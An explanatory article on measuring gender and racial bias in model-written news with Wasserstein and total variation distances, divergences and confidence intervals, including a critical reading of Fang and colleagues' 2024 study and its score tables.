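# Measuring demographic bias in generated text with the Wasserstein distance and confidence intervals over articles

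## Group words, word shares and distances between distributions

Demographic bias in generated text is a systematic imbalance in how a language model (a program that writes text in response to a prompt) mentions or portrays groups of people. A model might insult or stereotype a group, describe it in a colder tone, or just mention it less often than another. One way to measure this bias is to count the words tied to each group, turn the counts into shares, and compute how far those shares are from the shares in a reference text. In the best-known application, *Bias of AI-generated content*, Fang, Che and colleagues (2024) compared thousands of model-written news articles with human-written ones and gave each model a single score, an average Wasserstein distance with a 95% confidence interval.

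### One article, counted by hand

Suppose a language model receives the headline "Town library to reopen in May" and writes this (the article is invented):

> The mayor said he would reopen the town library in May. His sister, who runs the children's section, said she had waited a year for the news. Her father learned to read there. He called it his second home.

A *group word* is a word counted as referring to one demographic group, and somebody has to list which words count. Fang and colleagues listed 20 female words and 20 male ones, mostly pronouns and family terms. By their list, the library article has three female words (sister, she, her) and five male ones (he, his, father, he, his). "Mayor" doesn't count because it can refer to anyone. Neither "wife" nor "husband" is on the list, so replacing "sister" with "wife" would lower the female count to two. A list alone works less well for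 race, because "black" refers to a person in "black teacher" but not in "black ball". Counting must therefore also depend on the neighbouring word.

The *word share* of a group is the fraction of an article's group words that belong to it. If $n_i$ is the count for group $i$, its share is

$$p_i = \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}.$$

Here the female share is 3/8 = 0.375 and the male share is 5/8 = 0.625. The shares form a distribution, which is a set of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. An article with no group words has no shares, because the formula would divide by zero, so the analysis excludes it. Shares also don't show how many group words an article contains. 3 words out of 8 and 300 out of 800 give the same shares, although the larger count is much better evidence about how a writer usually writes. Shares count words rather than people, so the five male words above refer to only two men,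 and the three female words to one woman.

### Bias as distance from a reference

Whether a female share of 0.375 is biased depends on the *reference distribution*, the group shares that the text is compared with and that count as no bias. Suppose a newspaper ran its own story under the same headline, with five female words and three male ones. The same model article then has a female share that is 0.25 too low compared with that story, but only 0.125 too low compared with an equal split. If the newspaper's story had also had three female words out of eight, the gap between the article and the story would be zero.

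In this kind of measurement, demographic bias means deviation from a stated reference, so a score is close to meaningless without its reference. A distance formula cannot determine whether the reference itself should count as unbiased.

With two groups, the gap is easy to read off. The female share is 0.25 too low and the male share 0.25 too high, and these are one and the same quarter, seen from both sides. The *total variation distance* extends this to any number of groups. If $p_i$ is the share of group $i$ in the generated text and $q_i$ its share in the reference, then

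$$TV(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

The formula includes a factor of one half because any gain in one group's share is an equal loss across the other groups, so the plain sum would count every discrepancy twice. For the library article, the formula gives ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25.

Suppose three groups, A, B and C, have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the generated text and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 in the reference. The differences are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2, so the distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.2. The distance is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when no group has a nonzero share in both.

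Because the distance uses absolute values, it doesn't show which group is underrepresented in the generated text. It would still be 0.25 if the model had written five female words and the newspaper three. The *signed difference*, generated share minus reference share, does show the direction. With the actual counts, it is −0.25 for the female words.

### Moving sand, and what each move costs

*Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) traces the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, to 1781, when Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume with the least effort. If one distribution replaces the pile and another replaces the ditch, the least effort needed measures how different they are. Monge required all the sand from one spot to go to one destination, which makes some problems unsolvable because sand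 from a single spot can't fill two holes. Leonid Kantorovich dropped this restriction in 1942, and his version is the one used today.

Write $\lambda_{ij}$ for the amount that moves from category $i$ to category $j$, and $c_{ij}$ for the *ground cost*, the price of moving one unit from $i$ to $j$. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into the other:

$$W(p,q) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,\lambda_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \lambda_{ij} = p_i, \quad \sum_i \lambda_{ij} = q_j.$$

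The two constraints require that everything that starts in category $i$ ends up in some category, possibly still $i$, and that every category $j$ ends up with exactly its share in the reference.

The Wasserstein distance then depends on the ground cost. For groups with no natural order, the usual choice is 0 for staying in the same group and 1 for moving to any other. In the three-group example, A and B each have 0.1 too much and C is 0.2 short, so the lowest-cost plan moves 0.1 from A to C and 0.1 from B to C. The total cost is 0.2, which is also the total variation distance. The two are always equal under this ground cost, because the total cost is the amount moved, and the least that must be moved is the combined surplus, which is what the total variation formula computes. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) contains a general proof. Fang and colleagues chose this ground cost,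 so their "Wasserstein distance" for one pair of articles is a total variation distance.

A 0/1 cost ignores how near or far apart the categories are, as total variation does. Sommerfeld and Munk (2016), in *Inference for empirical Wasserstein distances on finite spaces*, give accounting for these distances as the first attraction of the Wasserstein distance. But ignoring them seems right for demographic groups, because there is no agreed sense in which one racial group is "nearer" to a second than to a third, and any other cost would assume one.

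It is also easy to smuggle one in by accident. Suppose a programmer codes groups A, B and C as the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and sets the ground cost to the difference between the codes. Moving from A to C now costs 2, and the distance in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.3. List the groups in the order A, C, B instead, and it falls back to 0.2. Nothing about the texts has changed. (With only two groups, coded 0 and 1, the problem can't arise, because the only possible move costs 1 either way.)

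### When the values lie on a line

Other quantities do have an order. A sentiment score of 0.8 really is closer to 0.7 than to 0.1, and the same goes for word shares once each article contributes its share as a single number. The natural ground cost between two values $x$ and $y$ is then $|x-y|$, the distance between them. For this case Chewi and colleagues prove a convenient formula. Let $F(t)$ be the fraction of values in one set that are at or below $t$, and $G(t)$ the same fraction in the other set. Then

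$$W = \int |F(t) - G(t)|\,dt,$$

the area between the two cumulative curves. If both sets have the same number of values, there is a shortcut: sort each set, pair the values off in order, and average the absolute differences.

For example, suppose three generated articles have female word shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and three reference articles have shares of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. The sorted values differ by 0.1, 0 and 0.2, so the distance with cost $|x-y|$ is their mean, 0.1. A 0/1 cost would give 2/3, because two of the three values in each set have no exact match in the other. If the reference value of 0.8 were 0.61, the distance with cost $|x-y|$ would fall to about 0.04, but the 0/1 cost would still give 2/3.

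For scores between 0 and 1, the Wasserstein distance also equals the absolute difference between the fractions of the two sets that lie above a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) relied on this property in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, and liked it because they didn't have to choose a single cut-off for "positive" text.

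Survey scales work the same way. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, had models play people of a given country, sex, age and education and rate the importance of God in their lives from 1 to 10. They divided the distance by 9, its largest possible value, so that it runs from 0 to 1. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% of the real respondents had answered 10. The Polish model Bielik-11B answered 5 about 90% of the time, and the distance was 0.365. On this measure, answering 9 where a person would say 10 is a small error and answering 1 is a large one, whereas with a 0/1 cost the two errors would be equal.

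"Wasserstein distance" in a paper on bias can refer to quite different calculations. It helps to check what the mass represents (words within one article, or articles within a collection) and how the distance it moves is measured.

### Where the approach comes from

Others counted group words before Fang and colleagues did. *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) cites OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, in which the developers had the model continue phrases of the form "The [occupation] was a" and found that 83% of 388 occupations leaned male. The HELM benchmark, introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), counted group words over all of a model's output and compared the counts with an equal split, using formulas inspired by a 2019 paper by Bordia and Bowman.

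Distances between whole distributions came separately, from research on fairness in machine learning. Huang and colleagues compared the sentiment of texts whose prompts differed only in a detail such as a name or an occupation, and didn't count group words. Fang and colleagues combined group-word counts with distances between distributions and added a new reference, the human-written article whose headline had served as the prompt.

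Recent work still uses both group-word counts and distances between distributions. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) presents a software package that counts group words so that users can compare their shares with a reference of their choice. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the total variation distance to models that handle both images and text, with an equal split as the ideal.

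### From one article to thousands

A model's score is an average over many articles, and a different batch of headlines would have produced a different average. The articles are a *sample*, a limited selection from all the articles of that kind that the model could have written. Researchers want to know the average over all of those possible articles.

The *standard error* estimates how much the average would vary from one sample to the next. For $N$ independent articles, it is the standard deviation of the articles' values (their typical spread around the average) divided by $\sqrt{N}$, so halving it requires four times as many articles.

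A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The most common formula is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in AI-assisted student writing, measured the share of "agentic" sentences (roughly, ones that show a person as active and in charge) in 400 model-written essays based on men's biographies. The average share was 0.610, with a standard deviation of 0.161. The standard error is 0.161/√400, or about 0.008, so the interval runs from 0.594 to 0.626.

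The *bootstrap* finds a confidence interval by repeated resampling instead of a formula. A computer draws $N$ articles at random from the original $N$, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the score. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Czolgowski and Iyasele resampled survey respondents in this way, and their intervals narrowed from about 0.30 wide for groups of around 10 people to under 0.05 for groups of more than 300.

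All of this addresses random variation between samples, but not *estimator bias*, a systematic gap between a statistic's average value and the true quantity. Estimator bias is unrelated to demographic bias. Distances are prone to it because they can't be negative, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out. Suppose a model and a newspaper both use female and male words equally often, and every article contains exactly one group word, chosen as if by a coin toss. When a model article is compared with a newspaper article, the distance is 0 if their words match and 1 if they don't, and each happens half the time. The average distance is therefore 0.5, even though the model and the newspaper use the words at the same rates, and a million such pairs of articles would produce a very narrow confidence interval around 0.5.

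## What the mathematics says the averaged distance measures

Fang and colleagues' score is an *averaged paired distance*. They calculate the Wasserstein distance within each *matched pair*, which is a generated article and the human-written article whose headline prompted it, and then average over all the pairs. With their 0/1 ground cost, the distance within a pair can be calculated with simple arithmetic on percentages. The averaging causes most of the difficulty in interpreting the score.

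### Why a 0/1 cost gives the total variation distance

Suppose four groups, A to D, have shares of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05 in a generated article and 0.25 each in the reference. Under a 0/1 cost, the total cost is the share that moves between groups, which is 1 minus the share that stays.

The amount that can stay in a group is at most the smaller of the group's shares in the generated article and the reference. This limit is 0.25 for group A, which is its share in the reference, and 0.05 for group C, which is its share in the generated article. The limits for the four groups add up to 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.6, so every possible plan moves at least the remaining 0.4.

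We still need a plan with a total cost of only 0.4. A and B each have 0.2 too much, and C and D are each 0.2 short. The total surplus equals the total shortfall because both sets of shares add up to 1. *Drawing with Distance* (Jacobs, 2024) gives a plan that works for any number of groups. Each group with a surplus divides it among the groups that are short, in proportion to their shortfalls. In the example, A and B each send 0.1 to C and 0.1 to D, for a total cost of 0.4.

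Total variation is this same surplus. Putting the steps together,

$$W(p,q) = 1 - \sum_i \min(p_i, q_i) = \sum_{i:\,p_i > q_i} (p_i - q_i) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i| = TV(p,q).$$

Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, also give a definition of total variation that is easier to interpret, as the largest difference between the generated article and the reference in the combined share of any set of groups. In the example, that set is A and B, which together make up 0.9 of the generated article's group words and 0.5 of the reference's. The paper also notes that some authors leave out the factor of one half. Scores then run up to 2, so scores from two papers are directly comparable only if both use the same convention.

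### Two groups, three groups, and more

With two groups, the Wasserstein distance is the absolute difference in either group's share. For gender, the "average Wasserstein distance" is therefore the absolute difference between the female shares of the generated article and the newspaper article, averaged over the pairs. Transport theory adds nothing to this calculation, because changing the distance assigned between the two groups would only multiply every score by the same number.

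With three groups, the distance is the largest absolute difference in any one group's share. The three differences sum to zero, so the largest is the same size as the other two combined. The distance is half the sum of the absolute values, which therefore equals the largest one. In Jacobs's example, one urn holds 8 green and 2 blue balls, and another holds 5 red, 4 green and 1 blue. The differences in share are 0.4 for green, 0.1 for blue and −0.5 for red, so the distance is 0.5.

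Fang and colleagues state this shortcut for three groups and apply it only to White, Black and Asian. With four or more groups, it can give the wrong distance. In the example with groups A to D, the differences are +0.2, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, so the largest is 0.2, but the distance is 0.4. With ten groups, the largest single difference can be as little as a fifth of the true distance. Extending the method beyond three groups therefore requires the full sum.

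Even with three groups, where the distance is simply the largest gap, the average is a little hard to interpret because the group with that gap can change from one pair to the next. Suppose the White share is 0.3 too high in one article, the Black share in another and the Asian share in a third, and each time the other two groups are 0.15 too low. The average distance is 0.3, yet each group's share is right on average. A racial bias score of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean that any particular group is off by 0.3 overall.

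(Fang and colleagues also take a maximum over groups when they compare the sentiment of sentences. There the maximum is a choice of definition. Average sentiment toward women and toward men can both rise at once, so the differences needn't sum to zero and no transport problem lies behind the formula.)

Their paper gives the range of the word-level distance as [0,1), which excludes 1. But if a generated article has only male words and its matched article only female ones, even just one "he" and one "she", the distance is |0 − 1| = 1. They describe [0,1) as the range "in our evaluation", so perhaps they meant the values that came up in their data. The range of the measure itself is [0,1], which is also what Gibbs and Su give.

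### Pooled counts

The HELM benchmark adds up the counts of all articles and computes one *pooled share* instead of measuring each article separately. The two procedures can give very different results.

Suppose a model writes 100 articles whose group words are all female and 100 whose group words are all male, with the same number of group words in every article. The pooled female share is 50%, so the pooled distance from an equal split is zero. Each article on its own is 0.5 away from an equal split, the maximum possible. Both distances are correct, but the pooled one describes the collection as a whole and would also be zero for a model that balances every article.

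Pooling also changes how much each article counts, because a pooled share is an average of the articles' shares in which each article is weighted by its number of group words. Suppose one article has 10 female words out of 100 group words, and another has 4 out of 4. The mean of the two shares is (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55, but the pooled share is 14/104, or about 0.13. A few long profiles of male politicians can therefore outweigh many short items about women.

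Pooling usually makes differences look smaller, because gaps in opposite directions cancel, but it can also make them look larger. For example, a model might match the newspaper's shares exactly in two pairs of articles. In the first pair, both articles have only female words, ten in the generated article and one in the newspaper's. In the second, both have only male words, one in the generated article and ten in the newspaper's. The averaged paired distance is 0, but the pooled female shares are 10/11 for the model and 1/11 for the newspaper. This gap of 0.82 comes entirely from how many group words each article has.

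### Mean gap, set-level distance, paired distance

A researcher can also compare whole collections without pooling, by keeping one share per article and comparing the two sets of shares. Let $x_i$ be the female share of generated article $i$ and $y_i$ that of its matched human-written article, with $N$ pairs in total. The simplest comparison is the gap in mean share, $|\bar{x} - \bar{y}|$. The averaged paired distance is the mean of $|x_i - y_i|$. The *set-level distance* lies between these two. It is the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of shares over all generated articles and the distribution over all human-written articles, with $|x-y|$ as the ground cost.

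For two sets of $N$ numbers, the set-level distance comes from the cheapest way of pairing them off:

$$W_{\text{set}} = \min_{\sigma} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |x_i - y_{\sigma(i)}|,$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all possible one-to-one matchings. A transport plan could also split one article's weight among several partners, but the theory of linear programming guarantees that some one-to-one matching is at least as cheap. *Local moment matching* (2018) includes a short proof of this, and of the rule that sorting both sets gives the cheapest matching. The second part rests on a swap. Match generated shares of 0.2 and 0.4 with reference shares of 0.3 and 0.8. In sorted order the costs are 0.1 and 0.4, or 0.5 in total. Crossed over, they are 0.6 and 0.1, or 0.7. Uncrossing two matches never raises the cost, and repeated uncrossing ends in sorted order.

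The three measures always satisfy

$$|\bar{x} - \bar{y}| \;\le\; W_{\text{set}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |x_i - y_i|.$$

The right-hand inequality holds because matching articles by headline is one of the possible matchings. The set-level distance uses the matching that gives the smallest distance, so it can't be larger than the distance from matching by headline.

To prove the left-hand inequality, we add up the signed differences in any matching. The order of the reference articles doesn't affect the sum, so the average signed difference is always $\bar{x} - \bar{y}$. Replacing each difference by its absolute value can't reduce the size of the total, because gaps in opposite directions no longer cancel. This is true of every matching, including the one with the smallest total absolute difference.

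All three numbers must come from the same pairs. Fang and colleagues drop a pair if either article has no group words. If a researcher drops those pairs from the averaged paired distance but keeps any of their articles that do have group words in the set-level distance, the inequality can fail. The inequality also does not apply to pooled shares, as the two-pair example with a pooled gap of 0.82 shows.

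### Four headlines and three models

Suppose a newspaper's articles under four headlines have female shares of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and three models write articles under the same headlines.

| Model | Female shares, in headline order | Gap in mean share | Set-level distance | Averaged paired distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
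| C | 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Model A balances every article regardless of the headline. Its mean share is right, but its articles lack the newspaper's variety. The gaps between its shares and the newspaper's are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.2.

Across all articles, Model B has exactly the same mix of shares as the newspaper, but it writes mostly about women where the newspaper wrote mostly about men, and vice versa. The gap in mean share and the set-level distance are therefore both zero, and only the averaged paired distance is above zero.

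Model C follows the headlines but writes a female share 0.2 too low every time. This is what most people mean by bias against women, but Model C gets the same paired score as Model A, which has no overall tilt. A fourth model with shares 0.2 too high each time would also score 0.2 on all three measures. Separating these cases requires the signed differences, which are +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3 for Model A, averaging zero, and −0.2 throughout for Model C.

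If every generated article errs in the same direction, as with Model C, no gaps cancel and the averaged paired distance equals the gap in mean share. The set-level distance lies between these two, so it has the same value. A paired distance well above the gap in mean share therefore means that the errors go in both directions. This could happen because the model ignores headlines, like Model A, or because shares in short articles vary by chance, which can produce a sizeable score without any demographic bias.

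*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) encounters similar problems outside the news. It compares simulated business decisions, such as prices and order quantities, with those of human participants. Besides the Wasserstein distance, it reports how much of the mismatch comes from the average and how much from the spread, because an intervention can correct the average and still leave the spread wrong. In the table, Model C would need a correction to its average and Model A to its spread.

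Model B's failure is harder to catch because its average and spread are both perfect. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable problem in survey answers when it tested two ways of making a model answer like a given demographic group. Fine-tuning on text by members of the group came closer to the real answers to each question taken separately, but telling the model in the prompt whom to imitate did slightly better at reproducing which answers go together. Neither method matched the human pattern. In news articles, the corresponding relationship is between the headline and the share, and the averaged paired distance is the only one of the three measures that depends on it.

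The inequality extends to three or more groups. Each article then has a list of shares instead of one number, and the cost of matching two articles is the total variation distance between their lists. Lists have no single order, so a computer has to search for the cheapest matching instead of sorting. The gap in mean share becomes the total variation distance between the two average lists. Jacobs proves the general fact behind the left-hand inequality, that the distance between two averages is never larger than the average of the distances. In the earlier example where the White, Black and Asian shares were each 0.3 too high in turn, the distance between the average lists is 0 and the averaged paired distance is 0.3.

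### Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Total variation isn't the only way to compare two sets of shares. A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$KL(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which works with ratios of shares instead of differences. It has no upper limit, and it is infinite if a group is missing from the reference but present in the generated text. That rules it out for matched news articles unless someone modifies it. If a newspaper's article has only male words and the generated one has a single "she" among a hundred "he"s, the divergence is infinite, and so is the average over thousands of pairs.

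The usual fix is to replace the zero with a small number, but the divergence then depends heavily on the number chosen. For a generated female share of 0.1, setting the missing reference share to 0.01 gives a divergence of 0.14 (with natural logarithms, as in all the figures below unless stated otherwise), while setting it to 0.0001 gives 0.60. The total variation distance is 0.1 and can be computed without replacing the zero.

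Kullback–Leibler divergence is also asymmetric, so $KL(p\|q)$ and $KL(q\|p)$ generally differ. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) warns that swapping the human and model distributions could change the conclusion about which model is representative. Two groups are enough to reproduce this. Suppose the female share is 0.3 in the reference, 0.1 in Model D's text, and 0.55 in Model E's.

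| Measure | Model D (0.1) | Model E (0.55) | Closer to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.200 | 0.250 | D |
| KL(generated ‖ reference) | 0.116 | 0.135 | D |
| KL(reference ‖ generated) | 0.154 | 0.127 | E |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.032 | 0.032 | tie |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, in the last row, avoids both problems. It compares each distribution with their midpoint $m = \frac{1}{2}(p+q)$ and averages the results:

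$$JS(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}KL(p\,\|\,m) + \frac{1}{2}KL(q\,\|\,m).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays the same when $p$ and $q$ are swapped. It is always finite, because any group present in either text has a nonzero share in the midpoint. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark of randomness in language models' outputs, gives the divergence's maximum as log 2. With base-2 logarithms the maximum is 1, and *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) uses this version to compare emotion labels from people and from models. That paper also reports the average signed difference for each emotion, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence, like total variation, does not show which distribution gives an emotion the larger share.

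D and E tie, even though E's share is further off, because Jensen–Shannon divergence gives a gap of a given size more weight near 0 or 1 than in the middle. The divergence is 0.036 between female shares of 0 and 0.1, but only 0.005, about a seventh as much, between 0.5 and 0.6. Total variation is 0.1 in both cases. Whether the first change matters more is a question about bias, not mathematics. Someone who thinks that leaving women out completely is a special kind of failure might prefer Jensen–Shannon. But articles with only a few group words often have shares of exactly 0 or 1 by chance, and Jensen–Shannon would give those articles extra weight. Total variation is also easier to interpret, since a score of 0.2 can be read directly as 20 percentage points.

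In practice, total variation and Jensen–Shannon often give the same ranking. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports both for labels that models and people assigned to the debates. GPT-5's detailed labels were 0.57 away from the human ones by total variation and 0.47 by Jensen–Shannon, while a randomized baseline was 0.75 and 0.69 away. Apart from ties, both measures put all seven comparisons in the same order, but a value from one can't be substituted for a value from the other.

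### When an ordered ground cost adds information

Total variation, Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon all ignore the order of the categories, which suits demographic groups but not survey scales. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026), which compares model-based voting predictions with surveys, makes the same distinction by using Jensen–Shannon distance for gender and education and Wasserstein distance for age and income.

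It isn't always obvious whether categories are ordered. One could easily order education levels from primary school to university. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) judged only about 40% of the answer sets in OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions, to be clearly ordered. Even for those, a cost function has to assign a size to each step, and a move from "a lot" to "some" may not be as large as one from "not too much" to "not at all".

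Scores with different ground costs aren't directly comparable either. Jacobs proves that the Wasserstein distance is at most the total variation distance times the largest cost between two categories. Czolgowski and Iyasele scaled their ten-point answers so that the largest cost is 1 and the smallest cost between two different answers is 1/9. Their distance is therefore between one ninth of the total variation distance and the full total variation distance. They reported 0.365 for Bielik-11B, which would stay the same or rise, perhaps by a lot, under the 0/1 cost that Fang and colleagues used.

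The numerical order of the shares matters when comparing sets of news articles. If every generated article has a female share of 0.50 and every reference article has 0.51, the set-level Wasserstein distance is only 0.01, but total variation and base-2 Jensen–Shannon are both 1, and Kullback–Leibler is infinite. Sorting the shares into bins helps only if the values fall on the same side of a boundary. With bins that start at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, shares of 0.50 and 0.51 count as identical, but 0.49 and 0.50 count as completely different.

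*UnpredictaBench* deals with this by fitting smooth curves to both samples before computing the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It also reports the Wasserstein distance. Reporting both is useful because the Wasserstein distance measures how far values move and can give too little weight to differences in shape. If the newspaper's shares cluster tightly at 0.45 and 0.55 and a model's cluster at 0.50, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.05, although one set has two clusters and the other has one.

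## Generated news compared with the articles it was matched to

In a March 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*, Fang and colleagues applied the averaged paired distance to real news. All seven models scored well above zero. They concluded that every model was substantially biased and that ChatGPT was the least biased. How well the scores support these conclusions depends on how much the gaps cancel out across articles and on which articles were included in the average.

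### From headline to score

The researchers collected 8,629 articles, 4,860 from The New York Times (December 2022 to April 2023) and 3,769 from Reuters (April 2023). They chose recent articles so that no model could have seen them in training. The Times articles come from seven sections, including sports, health, arts and politics. More than half of the Reuters articles are about business and finance.

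The researchers gave six models each headline, such as "Argentina Wins the 2022 World Cup, Defeating France", and told them to write a news article with that title. These models were GPT-2, two sizes of GPT-3 (curie and davinci), ChatGPT, a model from Cohere, and Meta's LLaMA-7B. A seventh model, Grover, was designed to write news and received only the headline. All seven came out between 2019 and 2023, and newer models have long since replaced them.

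For gender, the researchers counted only the words on their list. For race, they counted "white", "black" or "Asian" when the next word was one of the 40 gender words or an occupation from a US Department of Labor database. They also counted people's names. A Google language tool found the names in the articles and linked them to Wikipedia pages, which the researchers read to classify each person by hand as White, Black or Asian. This added 27,453 names.

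The race score therefore probably depends a lot on which well-known people an article mentions. People without a Wikipedia page don't count, such as a "Professor John Miller" the model invented or a shopkeeper a reporter interviewed. But if the newspaper quotes one senator and the model quotes another, the racial shares can change completely.

The table gives each model's score, the average total variation distance within matched pairs.

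| Model | Gender score (95% interval) | Pairs | Race score (95% interval) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.1536 (0.1455–0.1617) | 3,594 | 0.2331 (0.2236–0.2426) | 3,738 |
| GPT-3-davinci | 0.1686 (0.1604–0.1768) | 3,807 | 0.2439 (0.2344–0.2534) | 3,854 |
| GPT-3-curie | 0.1860 (0.1765–0.1954) | 3,316 | 0.2655 (0.2554–0.2756) | 3,848 |
| Cohere | 0.1965 (0.1890–0.2041) | 5,067 | 0.2668 (0.2578–0.2758) | 4,793 |
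| LLaMA-7B | 0.2304 (0.2195–0.2412) | 2,818 | 0.2913 (0.2788–0.3039) | 2,764 |
| Grover | 0.2407 (0.2329–0.2485) | 5,671 | 0.3740 (0.3638–0.3841) | 5,410 |
| GPT-2 | 0.3201 (0.3110–0.3291) | 5,150 | 0.4025 (0.3913–0.4136) | 4,203 |

ChatGPT's gender score means that the female share in its articles differed by an average of about 15 percentage points, in either direction, from the share in the newspaper's version. For GPT-2 the difference was 32 points. The models rank in the same order for gender and race. Every model's race score is higher than its gender score, but this doesn't show that racial bias was worse, because the race score covers three groups and uses a different way of counting.

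Fang and colleagues also compared the sentiment of sentences about each group, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average gaps ranged from 0.140 to 0.170 for gender and from 0.135 to 0.189 for race. Cohere's model had the smallest gap and GPT-2 the largest in both cases.

### A distance of 23 points and a shift of 2

For race, the researchers also reported the average signed differences, in percentage points. These look very different from the scores.

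| Model | Race score, in points | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 23.3 | +2.35 | −1.93 | −0.42 |
| GPT-3-davinci | 24.4 | +2.47 | −2.27 | −0.20 |
| GPT-3-curie | 26.6 | +4.67 | −4.13 | −0.55 |
| Cohere | 26.7 | +2.60 | −2.68 | +0.08 |
| LLaMA-7B | 29.1 | +2.65 | −2.80 | +0.15 |
| Grover | 37.4 | +20.07 | −11.74 | −8.34 |
| GPT-2 | 40.3 | +3.62 | −1.97 | −1.65 |

If ChatGPT had made the same error in every pair, its race score would equal its largest average shift, 2.35 points. The actual score is ten times as large, so about nine tenths of it comes from gaps that cancel out when averaged across pairs.

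For example, suppose there are 1,000 pairs and every article mentions people of only one race. In 128 pairs, the newspaper's article mentions Black people and the model's mentions White people. In another 105, the reverse is true, and in the remaining 767, both articles mention the same race. The distance is 1 in 233 pairs and 0 in the rest, so the average is 0.233. The White share is (128 − 105)/1,000, or 2.3 points, higher in the model's articles than in the newspaper's. These figures are roughly ChatGPT's.

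The real gaps were surely less regular, but they varied widely. The interval for ChatGPT's White difference runs from 1.21 to 3.49 points over 3,738 pairs, which implies a standard deviation of about 36 points. Differences of 30 or 40 points in either direction must have been common.

Although the shift is small, ChatGPT's interval for the Black share, −2.98 to −0.88, excludes zero, as does every other model's. For the Asian share, only the intervals for Grover and GPT-2 exclude zero. The signed differences therefore suggest that most of these models mentioned Black people a little less than the newspapers did, relative to the other two groups.

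Grover is the exception. Its White share was 20 points too high on average, so more than half of its distance was a consistent tilt toward White people. GPT-2 has the worst race score, but its White share was less than 4 points too high on average. Someone who used the score to choose between these two models would pick Grover, which has a much larger tilt.

Gaps that cancel out on average may still matter to the person who receives a single text. In *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) compared how much information models gave to men and to women, using about 870 questions from online forums on education, jobs, personal finance and health. They found no significant difference within any of the four areas, but they found substantial differences on most individual questions, some in favour of men and some of women. They argue that this is still a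 concern because a typical user asks one particular question.

The argument doesn't carry over easily to the race scores for news. A woman is worse off if she gets a less thorough answer about her pension than a man would. But when a generated article quotes a different senator from the one in the newspaper, no one is necessarily worse off, even if the senators are of different races.

For gender, Fang and colleagues don't report an average signed difference over all pairs, so the same check isn't possible from their published figures. They report how often the generated article's female share fell below the newspaper's, but only for pairs in which the newspaper used a female word, and chance strongly affects those percentages.

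### The pairs that drop out

A pair counts only if both of its articles contain group words. For gender, this leaves about 42% of the 8,629 pairs for ChatGPT, 33% for LLaMA-7B and 66% for Grover.

Some pairs have no score because the newspaper's article contains no gender words, as may happen in a report on bond yields. This can't explain the differences between models, because all of them received the same headlines. Grover has 5,671 scored pairs, so at least 5,671 newspaper articles must contain gender words. ChatGPT has a score for at most 3,594 of these. For the other 2,077 or more, over a third, it either generated an article without gender words or returned no article. The same is true of LLaMA-7B for at least 2,853, about half.

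Many of the articles missing from ChatGPT's scored pairs had mentioned women. Grover's scored pairs include 3,037 newspaper articles with female words, while ChatGPT's include only 2,045. So in at least 992 cases, the newspaper used words like "she" or "mother", ChatGPT's version had no gender words, and the score excluded the pair. This may not be bias, since ChatGPT's articles averaged 292 words against the newspapers' 675, and a shorter article has less room to mention people. But a measure of how often a model mentions women should reflect these omissions.

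LLaMA-7B may also have often responded to the original prompt with text that was too short or too garbled to contain any group words. When the researchers reworded the prompt for a separate experiment, the number of its scored pairs with female words in the newspaper article rose from 1,627 to 2,446, while the numbers for Grover, GPT-2 and Cohere barely changed.

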